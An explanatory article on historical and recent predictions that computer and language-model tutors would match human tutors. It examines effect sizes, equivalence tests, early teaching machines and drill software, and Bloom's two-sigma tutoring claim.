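# Predictions that computer tutors would match human tutors, and what happened

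## What computer tutors are and how their success is measured

A computer tutor is software that teaches one student at a time by setting a task, responding to what the student does, and choosing the next task accordingly. Private human tutoring is effective but expensive, and since the 1960s researchers and companies have predicted that machines would soon provide equally good tutoring cheaply to everyone. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, date the explicit aim of using artificial intelligence to copy human tutors to the early 1970s. How often such predictions have come true depends heavily on the measure, because the same program can show a large benefit on one test and almost none on another.

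### Three kinds of software

Computer-assisted instruction is the older and simpler kind of computer tutor. The program presents a short block of material, asks a question, marks the answer and moves on. It judges only the final answer, not the student's working. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) note in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that students therefore get help only at the end of a problem.

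An intelligent tutoring system follows the steps in a student's work. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes it as two loops, an outer one that chooses tasks and an inner one that runs once for every step the student takes. For example, a student solving 2.3x − 19.01 = 23.44 might type 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01, then 2.3x = 42.45, then x = 18.46. Each line is a step, and the system can mark it or offer a hint before the student goes on. If the student types 18.45 instead, the system can give advice about rounding if its designers anticipated rounding errors. Otherwise it can only mark the line wrong. The loops rely on a model of the subject, which people have to build by hand, and a running estimate of what the student knows, which the outer loop uses to pick the next problem.

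A language-model tutor can converse freely because it runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It may take very little work to build. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. They built each tutor from an off-the-shelf model and two sets of written instructions, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for the live conversation. Nobody programmed in the steps of a correct solution. The models wrote their own practice questions and answer keys, and students using the most-disputed model challenged about 11 per cent of the answers to the mathematics problems they attempted. A challenge doesn't prove that the answer was wrong, but a hand-built answer key avoids the risk of errors introduced by a model.

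### Effect size

Tests differ in length and marking, so researchers convert results to a common scale called the effect size, written d:

d = (average score of the tutored group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If tutored students average 66 on a test, untutored students average 60, and the standard deviation is 15, then d = (66 − 60) ÷ 15 = 0.4. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average tutored student would outscore about 66 per cent of the untutored group, so an average student would move from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. (The match with the score of 66 is a coincidence.)

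The same conversion can be applied to four figures that recur in arguments about tutoring. An effect of 0.1 moves an average student to the 54th percentile. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, found that this was the median effect in randomised trials of educational programmes, in which chance determines which students, classes or schools get the programme. An effect of 0.37, the average for human tutoring according to Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), moves the student to the 64th percentile. VanLehn's 2011 review found a median effect of 0.79 for human tutors, which corresponds to the 79th percentile. The effect of two standard deviations that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed for tutoring in 1984 would move the student to the 98th.

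The number of percentile points a student gains from a given effect depends on where the student starts. Kraft calculated that an effect of 0.23 moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th only to the 15th.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble. If the students in the example had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 7.5, the same six marks would have produced an effect of 0.8. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* (2026) draws on 197 studies in poorer countries and reports that one extra word read per minute corresponded to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the test and the children. A programme in Nigeria had an effect of 0.42, with gains of one and a half letters and a third of a word per minute, while one in Colombia had an effect of 0.17, with gains of eight letters and five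 words. Raw gains should therefore be considered alongside d where they are available.

### Why one tutor can earn several numbers

A computer tutor's measured success depends heavily on which students its users are compared with. Kulik and Fletcher cite a review of 35 evaluations in colleges, in which users of intelligent tutoring systems scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had no instruction, 0.37 higher than students in ordinary classes, and 0.25 lower than students with human tutors. These figures come from different studies, so the choice of comparison group may not fully explain the differences between them. Still, a company could truthfully advertise a large effect for a product that teaches less well than a person, by comparing its users with students who had no instruction.

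The choice of test matters at least as much. A narrow test covers only what the study taught, while a broad test, such as a state exam, covers a whole subject. Across 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.73 on tests that the evaluators or course staff had developed and 0.13 on standardised ones. The big trials mostly used standardised tests, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference. But a 1997 evaluation of a single algebra tutor also found a larger effect on the researchers' own problem-solving tests (0.99) than on standardised ones (0.36). The measured effect of human tutoring is also smaller on broad tests. Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) cites an older review that found an effect of 0.84 on narrow tests and 0.27 on broad ones.

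Researchers disagree about which result to believe. One argument for the narrow test is that the algebra tutor taught students to reason through problems, and a multiple-choice exam that rewards recognition may miss what they learned. Kraft worries that a large gain on a specialised test may reflect knowledge that does not transfer to anything else. Wolf and Harbatkin, using studies from the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, found larger effects on tests written by people with a stake in the programme than on independent tests, and differences in study quality did not account for the gap. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* analysed individual test questions and explained part of the gap, reducing it from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.15.

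A broad test seems the fairer way to judge a prediction that software will do the work of a private tutor over a school year. A narrow test distorts the comparison less when software and a human tutor teach the same material to two groups who then take the same test, since whatever inflates one group's scores probably inflates the other's. The result then holds only for that material.

Timing matters too, because effects measured on the last day of a course are usually larger than effects measured months later.

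Researchers can either average over every student given access to a tutor or estimate the effect on those who actually used it. In Kraft's example, an intensive human tutoring programme in Chicago high schools, only 41 per cent of the students offered tutoring took it up. The effect of receiving tutoring was 0.23 and the effect of offering it was 0.13. Both figures are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy a programme mostly needs the effect of offering it. Comparing heavy users with light users is less reliable, because students who choose to practise more are likely to be keener to begin with, so some of the difference in their results may come from keenness rather than the software.

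### What counts as a large effect

For decades researchers called an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who based those labels on a handful of laboratory studies, mostly of undergraduates. Kraft replaced them with benchmarks drawn from 1,942 effects in 747 randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests. On that scale anything under 0.05 is small, 0.05 up to 0.20 is medium, and 0.20 or more is large. Interventions look more effective in small trials. The median effect was 0.24 in studies of 100 students or fewer and 0.03 in studies of more than 2,000. Failure is also common, with 36 per cent of effects below 0.05 (Kraft, 2023, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*).

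These small benchmarks seem more reasonable when compared with the progress students make in school. By fifth grade, students improve by about 0.40 standard deviations or less in a year, and schooling accounts for only about 40 per cent of that.

Human tutoring is therefore a strong intervention, though the standard it sets for machines is lower than Bloom's number suggests and varies between estimates. The review's average of 0.37 fell to 0.29 in the peer-reviewed version, according to Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale?*, an analysis of 265 randomised trials, found that the effect of large American programmes on standardised tests was a third to a half of the average across all the trials. A machine could match the human tutoring that a large school district delivers and still be much less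 effective than a good private tutor.

### When "no difference" means parity

A computer tutor achieves parity if its students learn as much as a human tutor's students in a direct comparison. Researchers often report "no significant difference" between the two groups, but that result alone does not show that they learned equally.

In a trial with 30 students in each group, the human tutors' students might average 66 and the computer tutor's students 62, again with a standard deviation of 15. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 4 marks in the computer's favour to about 12 in the human tutors' favour. The trial was too small to distinguish equal performance from a large advantage for the human tutors. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant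 result may only mean that the study lacked the power to detect a real effect.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the tutors perform about equally well. Before seeing the data, the researchers decide how large a difference would matter, say 0.2 standard deviations either way. They then run two one-sided tests to see whether the data rule out the machine being worse by at least that much, and whether they rule out its being better by at least that much. They can call the tutors equivalent only if both tests succeed. The usual shortcut is to check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the limits.

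Showing equivalence takes many students. Lakens calculates that a study needs 429 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 0.2, even when the true difference is zero, and 1,713 per group for limits of 0.1. With 70 per group, the limits must be as wide as 0.5. That is more than the average benefit of human tutoring, so a useless tutor could count as equivalent to a good one in a trial of that size.

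Whether two kinds of tutoring count as equivalent depends on the limits chosen for the test. Northcutt and colleagues set theirs at a quarter of a standard deviation of the students' gains, or 4.09 percentage points on the test. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more, so the result fell within the limits. But the AI tutors' whole advantage over no tutoring was only about 6 points, so they could in principle have lost well over half of it and still counted as equivalent. The result is persuasive because the interval excludes any shortfall much bigger than 2 points. The mathematics section alone also passed the equivalence test. The verbal section did not, though failing such a test does not by itself show that the AI tutors taught worse.

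### Four claims inside one prediction

"Machines will match tutors" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

The mildest claim is about capability, that the software can do what a tutor does, such as solve the problem, find the mistake and give a sensible hint. Researchers can check this without teaching anyone, by testing the software or having expert tutors rate its work. For a long time the field did little more than this. Corbett and colleagues complained that researchers judged intelligent tutoring systems by the standards of artificial intelligence, and estimated that only about 2.5 per cent of papers at two conferences in the 1990s compared students' results with those from another way of learning. Ratings of a tutor's work also don't always match how much its students learn. In the GRE trial, some models whose teaching was rated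 poorly still produced gains on a par with those from human tutors.

Claims about how much a computer tutor helps people learn must be tested with students. The best evidence that it matches human tutors is a randomised trial that compares the two, tests all students without assistance, and passes an equivalence test with sensible limits. A broad test some months later would strengthen that evidence. Producing better results than an ordinary class or no help is a real achievement, but it does not show that a computer tutor matches human tutors.

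Uptake is the share of students with access who use a tutor as much as its makers recommend. Usage records can measure it if they cover everyone who had access and come from a field trial, which is run in ordinary classes with ordinary staff. Hour-long sessions with paid volunteers cannot show how much students would use the tutor in everyday life.

Success can also mean substitution, in which software takes over work that a person would otherwise be paid to do. Measuring this requires comparing hours of tutoring sold, fees and employment with what they would have been without the software. Test scores are little evidence of it. VanLehn remarks that a tutoring system need not replace a teacher, and describes algebra classes that used one two days a week while the teacher helped students who were stuck. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi,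 2025) reported that students in a British trial who chatted with a language model did "at least as well as" those who chatted with human tutors, but expert tutors checked every message the model drafted, so people still had to be paid. Software can also reach millions of students who would never have had a tutor, and displace nobody. Conversely, a school short of money might replace its tutors with a cheaper program that teaches less well.

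## 1958–1980: teaching machines and the prediction of a tutor for every child

*Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) compared a hand-operated mechanical device to a private tutor before classrooms had computers. B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist, had trained animals by rewarding each small step towards the behaviour he wanted, and he thought people could learn spelling or physics in much the same way.

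### Skinner's machine

A disk inside the machine held 30 short items, which Skinner called frames. The student read one frame through a window, wrote a word or phrase on a strip of paper and lifted a lever. The lever moved the written answer under a transparent cover, where the student could no longer change it, and uncovered the correct answer beside it. If the two matched, the student pushed the lever sideways, and that frame did not come up again. The student kept working through the disk until no frames were left. A version for younger children checked the answers itself and would not advance until the child had set the right letters or figures.

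Pupils learned mainly from the order of the frames. One sequence of six taught the spelling of "manufacture". The pupil copied the whole word, then the part it shares with "factory", and then the part it shares with "manual". After that, the pupil filled in some missing letters and finally spelled the word without a model. Skinner wanted steps so small that even a weak student would rarely go wrong. He also wanted students to compose their own answers, because he thought the plausible wrong answers in a multiple-choice test could teach mistakes.

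Skinner wrote that the effect on each student was "surprisingly like that of a private tutor". The machine kept the student busy, made the student master each point before the next, presented only material the student was ready for, gave hints, and confirmed right answers at once. But everyone using a disk worked through the same frames, so the machine adapted mainly to each student's pace. He estimated that 15 minutes a day would be enough for a programme covering several years of spelling, and another 15 for arithmetic. He expected teachers to keep their jobs, teach more students in fewer hours and have grounds to ask for better pay.

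Skinner had little evidence of how much students learned from the machines. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates had used them for part of a course on human behaviour, and most said they learned more in less time than usual. Skinner did not examine them on the machine material, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet attempted a large-scale evaluation. He also knew that an earlier prediction had failed. The psychologist Sidney Pressey built self-marking test machines in the 1920s and expected an "industrial revolution" in education, but gave up the work in 1932.

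### A tutor like Aristotle

Unlike Skinner's disks, computers could give different students different problems based on their past answers. The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* (*Scientific American*, September 1966) that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have what Alexander the Great had as a prince, a personal tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

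Suppes argued that critics of individual tuition objected to its expense, not its merits. A computer could store a whole curriculum and every student's record, and use the record to choose the next problem. Existing machines had enough storage for this, and new time-sharing systems let many people use one computer at once. Suppes thought the main obstacles were pedagogical. Nobody knew how far teaching could usefully vary between students, or in what order to teach even elementary mathematics. He estimated that there were more than 10^100 possible sequences for that subject.

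The article described three kinds of program at very different stages of development. Drill-and-practice programs were already running in schools. In one elementary school near Stanford, each of eight classrooms had a teletype, an electric typewriter connected by telephone to the university's computer. Each child used it for five to ten minutes a day, usually for 20 exercises on something the teacher had already taught. If the child answered wrongly or took longer than about ten seconds, the computer repeated the exercise, and after a second failure it printed the answer. A child who got more than 80 per cent right moved up one of five levels the next day, and one who got less than 60 per cent right moved down. Suppes said these thresholds were based on intuition and not on any specific theory.

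Tutorial programs were meant to take over most of the teaching of a subject. One taught first-graders words such as "top" and "first" by asking them to point a light pen at pictures on a screen. Another taught logic. It checked each step of a student's proof and accepted any valid route, an early form of the approach used by the step-by-step tutors of the 1980s. If a pupil completed every branch of a tutorial lesson without reaching the required standard, the computer called a teacher.

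Dialogue programs, in which a student could ask questions, existed only as elementary prototypes. The prediction depended on this kind of program, the furthest from working, because Alexander could presumably ask Aristotle whatever he liked. Suppes himself acknowledged that the computer would have to understand the meaning of a sentence and, for young children, recognise speech too. Two years later, his list of the programs running at Stanford, in *Computer-Assisted Instruction* (1969), included drills and several tutorial courses, one in university Russian, but no dialogue system. Feurzeig and Papert remarked in *CAI problems and prospects* (1969) that a computer giving drills need not be intelligent, "only useful".

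### What business expected

Others shared Suppes's optimism, although some were more careful about dates. Charles Silberman (1966), in *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door*, reported for *Fortune* that electronics companies were buying publishers or joining with them to enter the education market. RCA's chairman explained its merger with Random House by saying that the publisher had the software and RCA had the hardware. Silberman replied that neither side yet had the software or the hardware for education.

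He expected the payoff to take at least five years and "more probably ten or fifteen". No manufacturer had begun to work out how a machine could respond to speech or correct an ordinary essay, and none had promised a machine that could compete with conventional teaching on cost. Writing a good programme of Skinner's type cost $2,000 to $6,000 for each hour of student work. By then most programmers had given up the machines and were printing their frames in books, where students covered the answers with a ruler.

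Silberman nevertheless thought computers could, for the first time, fit teaching to each individual. He expected teachers to do less drilling and more tutoring, not to be replaced. Others predicted that computers would replace teachers. Before 1970, a sceptic in *Phi Delta Kappan*, a magazine for educators, called such optimistic forecasts a popular pastime and predicted slower change.

By 1970 Silberman had turned against the forecasters. In a report for the Carnegie Corporation, he criticised them for making extravagant predictions about computer-assisted instruction. Suppes had become more cautious by 1974, when he and two colleagues reviewed the research and acknowledged that most comparisons found no significant difference. They still thought small amounts of computer drill could be a useful supplement in elementary schools.

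### SCHOLAR and the problem of dialogue

The best-known early attempt at a conversational tutor was SCHOLAR, which Jaime Carbonell of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman described in 1970. It discussed the geography of South America. Ordinary teaching software stored prewritten questions and answers, whereas SCHOLAR stored facts as a network. The entry for Argentina, for example, was linked to entries for its capital and continent.

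When a student typed a question, the program looked up the relevant entry and built a reply from the facts attached to it. It could also make up its own questions by leaving out part of a fact, then check the student's answer against the network. It could combine links to work out facts that nobody had entered. For example, if the network placed Buenos Aires in Argentina and Argentina in South America, the program could work out that Buenos Aires was in South America. A student could interrupt the program's questions to ask one.

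This was an advance on drill, but people had to enter the facts by hand, and the program could interpret only a restricted range of English. Geography also suits a network unusually well, since many of its questions ask for a place, a size or a name. Suppes gave a harder example in 1966, when he asked why demand curves in economics are always convex to the origin. To answer that, a tutor needs an explanation and some idea of what is puzzling the student.

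A program that understood the question would still have had to decide what to say. In *The Future of Computers in Education*, Suppes (1978) told the US Congress that human tutors do this by intuition, without being able to explain how, but that programmers needed an explicit theory. He expected fully satisfactory computers that listen to be "many years" away. In *Past, Present and Future Educational Technologies* (1979), Suppes wrote that SCHOLAR and SOPHIE, a program that taught electronic troubleshooting, had great potential, but that students did not yet use either regularly in an ordinary educational setting.

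### What the evaluations measured

Suppes's 1966 article gave one detailed result. Fourth-graders practised 48 types of arithmetic exercise for six days, 24 problems a day, with no explicit instruction. Their success rate rose from 53 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and the average session time fell from 630 seconds to 279. Every pupil improved. But Suppes reported no comparison group for these pupils, and they were answering the same types of problem they had just practised, so the figures cannot be turned into an effect size for learning arithmetic. He said that early comparisons with classes that had no computers looked impressive, but he gave no numbers.

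More evidence followed as the drills spread. Suppes (1979), in *Current Trends in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, pointed to more than 40 studies of courses sold by Computer Curriculum Corporation, a company with which he was associated, and described the results as quite positive. Some of the studies used standard achievement tests, while others used the grade levels built into the courses, a very narrow measure of progress. Several found that pupils who spent longer at the terminals gained more, though this may be because keener pupils practised more. Suppes concluded that pupils who needed larger gains should have more sessions.

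The National Science Foundation paid for two larger projects in the 1970s, and outside evaluators from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) assessed both. PLATO, built at the University of Illinois, had graphic displays and touch-sensitive screens. In 1975–76 its elementary mathematics course ran in 13 classrooms in six schools, with four terminals in each room and about 325 pupils. According to Suppes, fourth- and fifth-grade classes that used PLATO clearly outperformed other classes on a special ETS test of fractions. The differences on whole numbers and graphs were not significant. The pupils also came to like mathematics more.

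ETS also evaluated PLATO in community colleges (Appel and Murphy, *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College*, 1977). Used alongside ordinary classes, PLATO produced no reliable difference in achievement. This may be because students did not use it much. In biology at three colleges, they used it for about 20,800 hours across 3,807 enrolments, or roughly five and a half hours each, while the lessons written for the course amounted to about 55 hours. Instructors decided how to use the lessons, which were mostly meant as a supplement, so low use does not necessarily indicate a lack of enthusiasm.

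TICCIT had the bolder aim of teaching whole community-college courses in mathematics and English at lower cost. *Creative Computing* (1976) reported that delays had cut its first classroom use to about 100 students and that its software still needed debugging. The ETS evaluation, reported in Alderman's *Evaluation of the TICCIT Computer-Assisted Instructional System in the Community College* (1978), compared classes with and without the system. According to Suppes's summary, TICCIT made no reliable difference when it was added to ordinary classes, but students did significantly better when it was a scheduled, integral part of the course.

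This apparent success is in doubt because completion rates were about 20 per cent lower in the TICCIT classes. If weaker students were the ones who dropped out, the average score of those who remained would have risen even if the computer taught them nothing extra. Suppes's summary gives no effect sizes for either project, so a college could not tell from it how large a "significantly better" result was.

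Suppes thought the evaluators had judged the technology too early. He wrote that relying on a single year's trial was like testing cars on the roads of 1905 and deciding to stay with horses. This is a reasonable defence of the technology's future, but a weaker defence of a 1966 prediction about the next few years, which a trial in the mid-1970s was well timed to test.

Researchers could estimate average effects once they began to combine studies statistically, a method called meta-analysis. James Kulik, Chen-Lin Kulik and Peter Cohen found in 1980 that computer-based teaching raised college examination scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. In 1983 Kulik, Bangert and Williams combined 51 evaluations from secondary schools and found an average gain of about 0.32 standard deviations on final examinations, enough to move an average student to the 63rd percentile. The gain was smaller on tests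 given months later.

That is close to the average of 0.37 that Nickow and colleagues found for human tutoring. But Kulik's studies compared computer users with conventionally taught classes, so they are not evidence that computers matched human tutors. They do show that simple software could help students well before software could hold a conversation.

### How the prediction fared

The Aristotle prediction made claims about both what computer tutors would be able to do and who would have access to them. It also implied that they would match human tutors, since a tutor as responsive as Aristotle ought to teach at least as well as an ordinary human one. Suppes did not predict that schools would do without teachers. In *Instructional Computers* (1992) he estimated that elementary pupils would spend at most 20 to 30 per cent of their time at computers.

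| Claim | By 1980 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Wrong: schools had drills and scripted lessons, and dialogue remained a research problem | Largely right: language-model tutors can converse on most school subjects |
| Parity | Not shown: the main evaluations compared computers with ordinary classes | Supported by the GRE trial, which did not test schoolchildren |
| Uptake | Wrong for the tutor he described, though drills had a substantial audience | Right about access for millions; regular use is a separate question |
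| Substitution | Not predicted for schools | Still not part of the prediction |

In late 1978, more than 150,000 students in 24 American states were using Computer Curriculum Corporation's drill courses almost daily. They typically spent about ten minutes a day on exercises that supplemented their lessons.

Students who worked on their own were harder to keep enrolled. In the mid-1970s Suppes's institute put terminals in the homes of exceptionally gifted children, most of them with IQs of 165 or more, and let them work as much or as little as they liked. By the middle of the first summer, eight of the 26 children were not working regularly to finish the logic course. Weekly goals did not change their habits, although four of the eight eventually finished. Suppes concluded that the dropout rate was a more significant measure than achievement for teaching at home.

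His university work came closer to replacing teachers. When Stanford lost a teaching post in set theory to budget cuts, the institute responded by developing a computer course in the subject. It aimed to keep small specialised courses going with a few teaching assistants and little or no intervention from the instructor. The computer helped to cover for the lost post but had not caused the loss.

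The 1966 prediction was right about the direction of change, but "a few more years" turned into more than half a century. In 1979 Suppes made new forecasts, after warning that detailed ones would be foolhardy. He expected widespread use in schools and colleges by 1990, substantial use at home by 2000, and by 2020 "or shortly thereafter" a computer tutor that could talk at length and recognise at least limited spoken replies. Chatbots that could do considerably more became widely available within a few years of 2020. One good date among several forecasts is not much evidence of foresight, but Suppes had now allowed decades for solving the language problems that he passed over in 1966.

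Suppes also had a forecasting method that could have led him to doubt his prediction. *Computer-Assisted Instruction at Stanford* (Suppes, 1971) proposed forecasting a technology's practical uses over the next decade from the previous decade's research, though Suppes was not certain how well the rule held. In 1966, the research that had reached daily use in schools consisted mostly of short arithmetic drills, and twelve years later most of those 150,000 students were doing short drills in basic skills.

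## 1984: Bloom's claim that tutoring raises scores by two standard deviations

By the early 1980s, reviewers had estimated the benefit of simple teaching software at about 0.3 standard deviations. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), Bloom reported that the average student with a human tutor finished two standard deviations, or two "sigmas", above the average student in an ordinary class, an effect more than six times as large. In middle and high school, that is something like five years of learning, according to Paul von Hippel's article in Education Next. It is also more than twice the test-score gap between American children poor enough to get free school lunches and those who pay full price.

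### A search for better group teaching

Bloom thought one-to-one tutoring was "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale", and he wasn't proposing a tutor for every child, human or machine. He was impressed that most students could evidently learn far more than they usually did. The "2 sigma problem" was whether a teacher with a class of 30 could get the same results as a tutor. A solution had to be something an average teacher could learn quickly and use with little more time or money than ordinary lessons.

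Bloom had worked for about 15 years on one candidate, mastery learning, in which students who do badly on a test get feedback and extra help, then take another test, repeating this until they reach a set mark. He put its effect at one standard deviation and looked for a second method that would add the other standard deviation. He guessed that the effects of two methods would add up if the methods worked on different things, such as the student and the teacher, or at different times.

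Leyton, one of Bloom's doctoral students, had teachers of second-year algebra and French go through the previous year's final exam, pick out what students would need for the new course, and spend the first week reteaching whatever each class had forgotten. With mastery learning added, the class finished about 1.6 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group. Another student, Tenenbaum, combined mastery learning with clearer explanations, more encouragement and more participation, and reported a difference of 1.7 standard deviations.

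Bloom's paper discussed computers in one short passage. Some of his students had used courses on PLATO, the Illinois system, which seemed to work very well for highly motivated students. Bloom suggested finding out whether any computer course could bring a sizeable share of students up to the two-sigma level. He wanted researchers to measure completion rates and how much students remembered later, as well as test scores.

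### The two experiments

The two-sigma figure came from the dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, two of Bloom's doctoral students. They randomly assigned children to three kinds of teaching. In ordinary classes, about 30 children shared a teacher and took tests only for marks. The mastery classes were the same size and usually had the same teacher, but added feedback, extra help and retests. The tutored children learned everything from a tutor instead of attending class, and they also had feedback and retests.

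The fourth- and fifth-graders learned probability, and the eighth-graders learned cartography. Anania and Burke chose these topics because they were new to the children. The teaching took 11 periods over three weeks, and the final test on the same material followed immediately.

A couple of hundred children took part, according to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*. The tutors were undergraduates, and one of the studies had too few of them for two of the grades, so tutors there taught three children at a time.

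The average tutored child scored higher than 98 per cent of the children in ordinary classes, and the average child in a mastery class scored higher than 84 per cent. Tutored children spent more than 90 per cent of their lesson time on the task, compared with 65 per cent in ordinary classes.

Bloom's arithmetic did not inflate the result. He divided the difference in average scores by the standard deviation of the ordinary classes, where scores were more spread out than among the tutored children, so pooling the groups would have produced an even larger effect. But the result does not mean that tutoring lifts every student by two standard deviations, although No More Marking explains it that way. About a fifth of the children in ordinary classes did as well as the tutored children, and Bloom thought tutoring would probably not have helped them do better. The tests may have been too easy to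 show further progress among the top students.

### What the two standard deviations contained

Von Hippel read both dissertations expecting to be unimpressed. He found small but well-designed experiments and accepted that the gains were real. But he objected in Education Next that the tutored children had received much more than tutoring.

The most important extra was retesting. A tutored child who scored below 80 per cent on a quiz in Anania's study, or below 90 per cent in Burke's, got feedback on the mistakes and then took a new quiz, with further rounds if necessary. Children in ordinary classes took one quiz and moved on. Bloom wrote that tutored children needed very little of this corrective work, but Anania's results suggest otherwise. Her tutored children's scores rose from the first quiz to the retest by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three.

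Feedback and retesting also took about an extra hour a week, by Burke's account. That is a large addition to lessons that, at 40 minutes each, came to less than two and a half hours a week.

Students in the mastery classes were retested but had no tutors, so their results suggest how much retesting contributed. They scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the ordinary classes, which leaves about 0.9 of the two standard deviations for tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher attribute 1.2 to retesting and 0.8 to tutoring.

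Either way, the subtraction is rough, because no group had tutors without retesting. The 0.9 is what tutors added to mastery learning, and nobody knows what they would have achieved without it. Some of the 0.9 may also be due to training rather than individual attention, since only the tutors were trained to give hints, work step by step, ask leading questions and praise progress. Anania and Burke could have measured how much the training contributed by giving it to some of the class teachers too. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a long review of the evidence, cites VanLehn's point that the tutored children had to meet a higher standard on the quizzes than the mastery classes. That probably helped them, because mastery programmes with stricter pass marks tend to produce larger gains.

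### What earlier studies would have predicted

Bloom also printed a table that ranked teaching methods by effect, with tutoring first at 2.00. He had adapted it from one that Herb Walberg of the University of Illinois at Chicago had published a month earlier, in which the effect of tutoring was 0.40. Bloom kept the 0.40 but moved it down the list and labeled it "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", which means tutoring by other pupils.

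There is a reasonable explanation for the new label, which von Hippel finds puzzling. Bloom took the 0.40 from a 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, and Kulik and Fletcher describe the programmes in that review as peer tutoring. Bloom could fairly expect trained undergraduates to teach better than schoolchildren. In his appendix he also marked the two dissertations as "not effect size studies". Still, a reader who looked only at the table would not have known that the 2.00 came from two small experiments, while most of the figures below it were averages over many studies.

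Bloom's best-known graph shows smooth curves for the three kinds of teaching, with the tutored group far ahead. He drew the curves by hand to illustrate a difference of two standard deviations and did not fit them to any data. In a footnote, he mentioned that the tutored group's real scores were highly skewed.

The 1982 review was the best evidence then available on what tutoring usually achieved. It covered 65 studies and found an average effect of about 0.33 standard deviations according to von Hippel, or 0.40 according to Kulik and Fletcher. The second figure is probably safer, because Kulik co-wrote the review and both Walberg and Bloom printed 0.40. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students received tutoring, had found an effect of two standard deviations. Hartley's 1977 review of peer tutoring in mathematics had found an average of 0.60.

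The average effect was 0.84 on narrow tests but 0.27 on broad ones. Tutoring was also about 50 per cent more effective when it replaced lessons than when it supplemented them. Anania and Burke used narrow tests and replaced lessons with tutoring, so their design favoured a large effect.

The reviews of mastery learning show the same pattern. In 1990 the Kuliks and Robert Bangert-Drowns found an average effect of about 0.5 on tests written by teachers or experimenters and 0.08 on standardised tests. Other reviews that von Hippel cites put the effect of testing and feedback on narrow tests at 0.73 to 0.96. Adding these averages together gives a rough idea of what to expect from tutoring combined with mastery learning:

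| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Retesting and feedback | 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Both together | 1.34 to 1.80 | 0.35 |

The sum makes Bloom's result look much easier to explain, although effects from separate sets of studies do not always add up and Bloom could not have used the 1990 figures. A new topic, trained tutors and the absence of ordinary lessons could plausibly account for the rest of the two standard deviations. On a state exam, the same programme might raise scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

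### The dispute over mastery learning

The education researcher Robert Slavin challenged Bloom's figures in 1987. As Nintil recounts, he excluded mastery-learning studies that lasted less than four weeks or did not allow for initial differences between the groups. The four-week minimum would have excluded Anania's and Burke's experiments. None of the 17 studies he relied on had an effect as large as the one standard deviation Bloom claimed for mastery learning. In the seven that gave both groups equal teaching time and used broad measures, the median effect was about zero.

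Bloom replied that all but one of those seven studies had left out an essential part of his method, in which students help each other with the corrective work. He also preferred tests written by teachers, because they cover exactly what the lessons were meant to teach. That is a good reason to use them to check whether a lesson worked, but a weaker one for drawing conclusions, as Bloom did, about how much children could learn over a whole school career. The two men agreed that Bloom's form of mastery learning had no effect on standardised test scores.

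Other results in Bloom's paper suggest that his way of measuring was generous. His student Nordin helped teachers explain things more clearly and involve more of the class, and reported a gain of 1.5 standard deviations without tutors or mastery learning. If gains like that had carried over to ordinary schooling, schools would have had little need for tutors or computers.

### How the figure became a target for software

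Bloom had asked for better group teaching, but people who built teaching software drew a different lesson from his paper. According to No More Marking, they reasoned that one-to-one tutoring is the best form of teaching and there can never be enough human tutors, so technology should provide the tutoring and produce the two-sigma gains.

The last step does not follow from the experiments, which involved no software. A program that works with one student at a time may have little else in common with a trained tutor. A computer could most easily copy the quizzes, feedback and retests, which the mastery classes had without any tutors. Von Hippel thinks tutoring software depends more on these features than on anything resembling a tutor. If so, it could produce large effects on narrow tests and much smaller ones on broad tests.

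Two standard deviations nevertheless remained a target for decades. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the computer tutors built there were "solving the two sigma problem". The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, later looked for ways to personalise teaching that would produce "at least a two standard deviation improvement" in mathematics (Hess, *Academics and the People Who Don't Read Them*, 2024). Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, used Bloom's figure in the title of his 2023 talk promoting a chatbot tutor.

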